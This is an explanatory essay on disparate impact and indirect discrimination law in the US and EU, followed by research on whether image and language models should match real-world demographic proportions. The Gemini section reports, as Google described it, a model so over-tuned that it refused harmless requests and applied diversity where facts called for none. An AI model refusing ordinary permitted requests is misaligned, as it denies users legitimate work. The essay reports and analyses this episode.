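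Existing disparities still matter when an applicant tries to prove disparate impact. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite while most people in the other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough because it left out who was qualified for the other jobs, and that the workers had to identify the specific practices that caused the disparity. The justices feared that employers would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. In 1991 Congress overrode a different part of the decision by making employers prove that their practices were justified, but it kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

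In a 2015 housing case, the Court said that a strong causation requirement protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". This is compatible with *Griggs*, though it sounds like the infra-marginality principle. Duke Power's own requirement turned a disparity in schooling, which the company did not create, into a disparity in hiring.

### Intent and the limits on correction

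Disparate impact alone does not violate the US Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a person claiming a denial of equal protection must show a discriminatory purpose, even when a neutral law affects one race more than another. Three years later, the Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. The challenger had to show that legislators chose the policy at least partly because it would disadvantage women, not just that they knew it would.

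The Constitution also restricts attempts to correct disparities. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A college may consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life, but it has to treat the applicant as an individual. In the admissions example above, giving everyone in an underrepresented group the extra value λ is unlawful if the group is defined by race.

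Government bodies may still use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Foulds and colleagues' case for correction is much broader because it does not require proof of such discrimination. In its 2023 decision, the Court rejected general discrimination in society as a justification for racial preferences.

Employers can also break the law by reacting to a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable for disparate impact. The Court did allow employers to consider how to make a test fair to all groups while designing it. A company therefore has more freedom to compare algorithms before using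 one than to change the results afterward.

The law is less clear on how far an institution can go in reducing a disparity without using race. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a dispute over four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The district began to consider the poverty levels of applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students fell. It later adopted a lottery in which students from affluent schools need higher test scores to qualify. A group of parents alleges that the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans.

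Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students still did well compared with their share of applicants. Comparing these students' share of places before and after the change makes the parents' complaint easier to understand. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show that it harmed their group disproportionately. A decision for the parents could make it riskier to use different thresholds for rich and poor schools, even though neither threshold mentions race.

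### The federal retreat since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directed all agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review pending lawsuits and settlements. It also directed the attorney general to repeal or amend the disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules that December.

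The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) makes the fullest legal argument for the retreat. The Justice Department wrote the opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. On its reading, statistical disparities should lead to liability only when they suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

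The opinion would make each step of a disparate impact case harder for the applicant:

- The applicant would need strong evidence that the employer's practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer would only have to show that the practice was a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose.
- The applicant would have to prove that an alternative was equally effective, taking its cost into account.

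*Ricci* shows that the concern about pressure on employers is reasonable, but the proposed solution is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are related to the job, the kinds of requirement that Duke Power failed to justify. It responds that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and had introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is true, but the Supreme Court held that the absence of discriminatory intent did not excuse the requirements. In 1991 Congress also said that it was adopting the ideas of job-relatedness and business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

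The National Women's Law Center objects in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the opinion ignores more than fifty years of settled law and would make it easier for employers to exclude capable workers. A weak test of justification would also bring back the problem of redlining. An employer could apply one cutoff to a crude score that overlooks many good applicants, if the score was plausible and a better one cost more.

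The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not change Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation, and binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue their employers. The opinion also does not address disparate impact by age, and in 2025 a federal judge let a nationwide age discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants.

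In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints. It has since withdrawn much of its guidance. On June 29, 2026, it rescinded guidelines from 1979 that employers had relied on to defend affirmative action, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). In October it rescinded its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which can reflect unequal policing.

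The four-fifths rule, which is part of the Uniform Guidelines, may be rescinded next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC said the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Disparities may also become harder to detect, because the EEOC wants to stop requiring tens of thousands of employers to report their workforces' demographics (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026).

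Other agencies have made similar changes. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate impact rule, and the Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, arguing that they exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race.

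Lending regulators have also moved away from disparate impact liability. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims.

States can still enforce their own laws, and some have strengthened them. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. These laws may face challenges because the 2025 order also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*).

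### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so judges decide case by case whether a disadvantage is large enough.

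As in the United States, a disparity in society is not a sufficient defense. In 1986 the Court of Justice considered the case of a German department store that excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension plan. The store had not caused women to work part-time more often than men, but it still had to show that excluding these workers met a real business need. The Court has also restricted accurate statistical discrimination. In 2011 it struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data.

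Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell think European law should influence which fairness measures designers choose. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), they divide these measures into two kinds. A perfect classifier reproduces the outcomes in the data exactly, including any that result from injustice, and it always satisfies bias-preserving measures such as equalized odds. Bias-transforming measures, such as demographic parity, may require decisions to depart from the recorded outcomes.

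By this test, the no-amplification standard preserves bias when its baseline comes from the data, because a perfect classifier always meets it. The same is true of the single-threshold standard.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that European law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions as well as treating people alike. A bias-preserving measure can carry existing inequality into new decisions and so produce evidence of indirect discrimination. They conclude that anyone who uses such a measure to make decisions about people may have to justify it, and they recommend bias-transforming measures instead. Bias-preserving measures can still be legal, because an organization can defend the resulting disparity if it has a legitimate aim and the means are necessary.

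Their recommendation is less convincing as a general rule for choosing fairness measures. In the hospital program that used medical costs to predict need, demographic parity would have reduced Black patients' share of places, while a better label for need would have increased it. A designer cannot use the distinction between preserving and transforming bias to determine whether the label is right.

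Other legal scholars emphasize how much depends on the circumstances. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues compare fairness measures with the reasoning of European judges, and they warn in the subtitle that the law is "not a decision tree". Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some biased algorithms discriminate directly. This would matter greatly in practice, because an organization can usually justify indirect discrimination but not direct discrimination.

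European law also limits correction. In 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that let an employer choose a man for reasons specific to him. An algorithm that automatically lowers the threshold for women looks more like the rule the Court rejected.

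Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that develop high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. They must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they cannot otherwise find and correct bias. The Act does not set a maximum disparity, and it requires neither equal rates nor a single threshold.

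The Act also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez point out that this can be hard to establish with selective labels.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed letting companies process sensitive data to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

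## Should language and image models mirror society?

The single-threshold standard does not apply when someone asks an image model for a picture of an engineer, because the model has no applicant to score and no cutoff to set. Foulds and Pan pointed out that it does not apply to career counseling either, because no career is the favorable outcome.

The no-amplification standard still applies. If women are 20% of engineers but appear in 5% of a model's pictures of engineers, the model has made the disparity worse. However, a prediction that a borrower will repay can be proved wrong by a default, while no later event can show that a single picture was a mistake, because a woman and a man are equally correct answers to the prompt "an engineer". Whether the model matches society can therefore be judged only from the proportions across many pictures.

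### From labeling pictures to drawing them

Research on amplification began with systems that label pictures. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's labels for new photographs. Across 212 activities, the majority gender's share was on average 5 percentage points higher in the model's labels than in the training data, and about 7 points higher where that share already exceeded 70%.

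The model had learned that the activity is a clue to the person's gender, and relied on it too heavily. Zhao and colleagues adjusted all the predictions together to bring each activity's gender ratio close to the ratio in the training data. This removed about 40% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy. They took the data as their baseline, so their target for cooks was 33% male rather than 50%. Foulds and colleagues later did the same in their amplification measure for classifiers.

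### Generated workers and real ones

Researchers often use labor statistics as the baseline for image generators. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used the model Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. By an automated classification, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. All of the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women.

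Some of the errors reversed a real gap rather than exaggerating it. American cooks are more likely than American chefs to be white, but Stable Diffusion depicted most cooks as nonwhite and most chefs as white. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to the greater prestige of chefs, who earn nearly twice as much. A standard that only forbids widening a gap describes such errors poorly.

Newer models still draw too many men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covered 75 professions and found that the models drew men 8.5 percentage points more often than global labor data would predict. The models exaggerated the male majority in stereotypically male professions, but the gender shares in their pictures of stereotypically female professions did not differ significantly from the labor data. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women were 1% to 18% of the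 scientists that image models drew, compared with 48% of American scientists.

Models vary widely around the average. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two of them, Ideogram and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, with Finnish statistics. In occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women, women appeared in 48% of Ideogram's pictures and 3% of DALL·E 3's. Even in occupations that are over 90% female, DALL·E 3 drew women less than half the time, while Ideogram drew them 98% of the time. Generating pictures therefore does not inevitably cause amplification.

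A model can amplify a disparity even when it always gets the majority right. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that the image generator Midjourney depicted women for only 11 of 67 occupations. Seven of the 11 are mostly female in American data, one is mostly male, and the other three have no published figure. This comparison shows whether a picture fits the stereotype, but a model that always drew the most common kind of worker would pass it and never show the minority. If 60% of the workers in an occupation were men, all of its pictures would show men. A bank's threshold has the same effect when every applicant with a 60% chance of repayment is approved.

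### How the baseline and the prompt change the result

Researchers disagree about what distribution generated images should match. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) treats any significant departure from equal numbers of men and women as bias. *INFELM* (2025) measures the distance from a "groundtruth" that can come from official statistics. If an occupation is 90% female, a model that draws women 90% of the time is biased by the equal-numbers standard but matches a groundtruth based on those statistics.

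Official statistics also depend on how a government classifies jobs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that 46% of American cleaners are female, a figure that averages janitors and building cleaners (about 29% female) with maids and housekeepers (about 89% female). Women appeared in 8% to 20% of the models' pictures of cleaners. The models therefore underrepresented women by 9 to 21 percentage points if "cleaner" means a janitor, and by 69 to 81 points if it means a housekeeper.

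The training data provide a third baseline. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the captioned images used to train it. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images, their measure for each occupation is

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

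It is positive when the generated pictures are further from an even split. The average was 12.6 percentage points at first, but it fell as they made the comparison fairer:

| Training images used for comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All those whose captions name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Those whose captions do not mention gender | 8.7 |
| Those whose captions most resemble the prompts | 6.8 |
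| Those that meet both conditions | 4.4 |
| All, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.7 |

One reason is that people mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender in 68% of the images of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. The prompt "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions without gender words, most of which accompany pictures of men. Similarly, women were 25% of engineers in the training images, but 10% in both the generated images and the training images whose captions did not mention gender.

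Captions and prompts also differ in what they describe. A caption with the word "president" may be about the head of a company, while Stable Diffusion depicted the leader of a country when a prompt used the word without context. Choosing captions that resembled the prompts lowered the amplification more than leaving out mentions of gender did.

These differences explain much of the amplification but don't make it harmless. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to use training captions as prompts, so a user who asks for an engineer still gets a picture of a woman only 10% of the time. Their average also leaves out occupations where the majority gender in the training data differed from that in the generated pictures.

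Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect an audit's result as much as the choice of baseline. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. An auditor who tried only one of these prompts could report bias in either direction, depending on which one they chose.

### Whose society?

People all over the world use these models, but most of the studies above compare them with the United States. For gender, the choice between American and global data may not matter much on average. In the study of 13 models, the share of men in the pictures had a correlation of 0.87 with American labor data and 0.89 with global data. The choice matters more for race. Even if white people are 56% of software developers in the United States, they are presumably a much smaller share worldwide, so a model that matched the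 American figure would still overrepresent them for most of its users.

A model also defaults to a particular place when the prompt doesn't name one. Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for household objects, with and without naming a continent. When they named none, 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens most resembled those it generated for North America, though most of the world's front doors and kitchens are elsewhere. They call this a "view from nowhere", meaning a particular perspective that passes for a neutral one.

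The right statistics depend on the request, so no single table can fix this. A Finnish teacher making a worksheet about local jobs needs Finnish proportions. Someone illustrating a global report needs different ones, and a picture of the past should match the place and time it depicts.

### Gemini's false history

In February 2024, three weeks after Google added pictures of people to its Gemini app, users found that it drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis. Google had wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of its users around the world, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

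Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan 2024), a senior vice president admitted that some of them were "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports the two causes he gave. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without making exceptions for requests where a range is clearly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

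The episode, which people often cite as an argument against correcting disparities, is a better argument against correcting them in every context. There is a factual answer to what Nazi soldiers looked like, but not to what "a software developer" looks like. In lending, parity can cost the bank money and leave borrowers in default. If a model draws a higher proportion of female engineers than the workforce has, nobody is refused a loan or a job as a result, although the pictures would mislead someone who took them as evidence about the workforce.

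### Separating facts from fairness

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) named the cost of instructing models to be diverse, and proposed adding facts to the instructions. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, tried to define the cost mathematically. They scored models on how often they named the correct group and how evenly their answers were spread across groups. If a question has two possible answers and a model gives the correct one a fraction *a* of the time, its diversity score can be at most

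−a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a)

This limit is 1 if the model is right half the time, about 0.47 if it is right 90% of the time, and 0 if it is always right. But the limit applies only to a single set of answers. A model can be accurate about which sex lives longer and still draw men and women equally often when asked for a picture of a doctor, as long as it can distinguish the two kinds of request.

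Huang and colleagues therefore wrote two kinds of questions based on 19 American statistics. One kind is factual, such as which race has the highest poverty rate. The other describes a situation, such as a supermarket guard judging which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted, and the ideal model answers at random. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 96% of the factual questions about gender right and 55% of those about race, and scored 97 out of 100 for fairness on the situational questions. DALL·E 3 did little better than chance on the factual questions, with 58% for gender and 30% for race, but its task was harder because it had to draw "a person representing" the highest or lowest rate.

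A model that answers "male" to everything gets a perfect fairness score, because it treats opposite questions alike. This flaw matters for pictures because an image generator that never drew a woman would also pass.

The rule that group statistics should not affect judgments about individuals is also too broad. It is right for the supermarket, where a guard who relied on crime rates would treat innocent people as suspects. But the 19 statistics include diabetes rates, and a doctor who ignores race can underestimate an Asian American patient's risk, as in the screening example.

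### Difference awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models has wrongly treated almost any difference between groups as bias. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks, 32 would give a perfect score to a model that ignored group differences altogether. The paper defines "difference awareness" as the ability to treat groups differently when there is a good reason to.

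Tests of language and image models can be descriptive, normative or correlational. Descriptive tests ask about facts, such as whether a synagogue may legally limit its search for a director to Jewish candidates. Normative tests ask what ought to happen, and depend on values that the designer should state. Correlation tests, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as", leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Most studies of generated images of workers use correlation tests, which is why they can reach opposite conclusions about the same images.

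Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 descriptive and normative questions. Half call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b, which had nearly perfect scores on older benchmarks, rarely scored above 75% on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually made them worse at identifying real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

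Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognize such differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. In their remedy, the model first determines whether group membership matters, then answers the question. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on questions about whether an occupation should make an effort to recruit more Black or white Americans. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

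| Method | Correct when one group needs help | Correct when neither does | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 77% | 44% | 60% |
| Asked to reconsider (average of three prompts) | 25% | 91% | 58% |
| Two steps | 90% | 14% | 52% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the first column, where the two-step method did best with all ten models they tested. But GPT-5.6 Luna improved there mainly by recommending help almost every time. In the first step, it classified group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, when it was relevant in only 50%. The prompts moved the model between two blanket policies without making it much better at telling when group membership mattered. Google made a similar mistake with Gemini, which applied a policy of diversity to requests that called for none.

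What counts as "correct" is also contestable. The benchmark is based on the corrective view that a group's underrepresentation in a desirable occupation justifies an effort to recruit more of its members. Someone who accepts the no-amplification standard could reasonably answer that no effort is needed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values in their normative tests and advise against averaging the tests together.

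Sometimes a model can avoid choosing. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the same Turkish sentence. An image generator could likewise ask users what they want or show several versions, though this is less practical when a picture contains a crowd.

### When an accurate stereotype does harm

A model that matched the statistics perfectly could still do harm. Foulds and Pan discuss harms of representation, in which a system demeans a group or attributes negative traits to it, even if nobody loses a job or a loan. They cite Safiya Noble's research on Google, where a search for "three black teenagers" returned mugshots and one for "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. Even if arrest statistics could explain the difference, they wouldn't justify showing mugshots to someone who searched for teenagers.

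Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological research that found that repeated exposure to stereotypical images predicts discrimination and hostility, whether the images are real or fake. If real images can have this effect, accuracy is not a sufficient defense. They also cite a study in which African-American students did worse on exams when they felt pressure from stereotypes about their performance. But Bianchi and colleagues did not test how people respond to generated images, and the research they cite does not establish how much good it would do to show women as half of all engineers instead of 20%.

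The case for correction is stronger when a model gives advice. A career-counseling system that steers girls toward nursing because most nurses are women may help keep the proportions as they are, and the advice will then seem correct based on its next training data. Foulds and Pan reduced the stereotyping in their own system by pushing its recommendations toward parity.

Equal proportions do not prevent every harm of this kind, because they do not affect how a picture portrays people. OpenAI had adjusted an earlier version of DALL·E to show a range of skin tones, and its pictures of occupations showed that range. But when Bianchi and colleagues asked it for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person appeared to be listening to somebody else. When they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the picture showed the woman leading the meeting.
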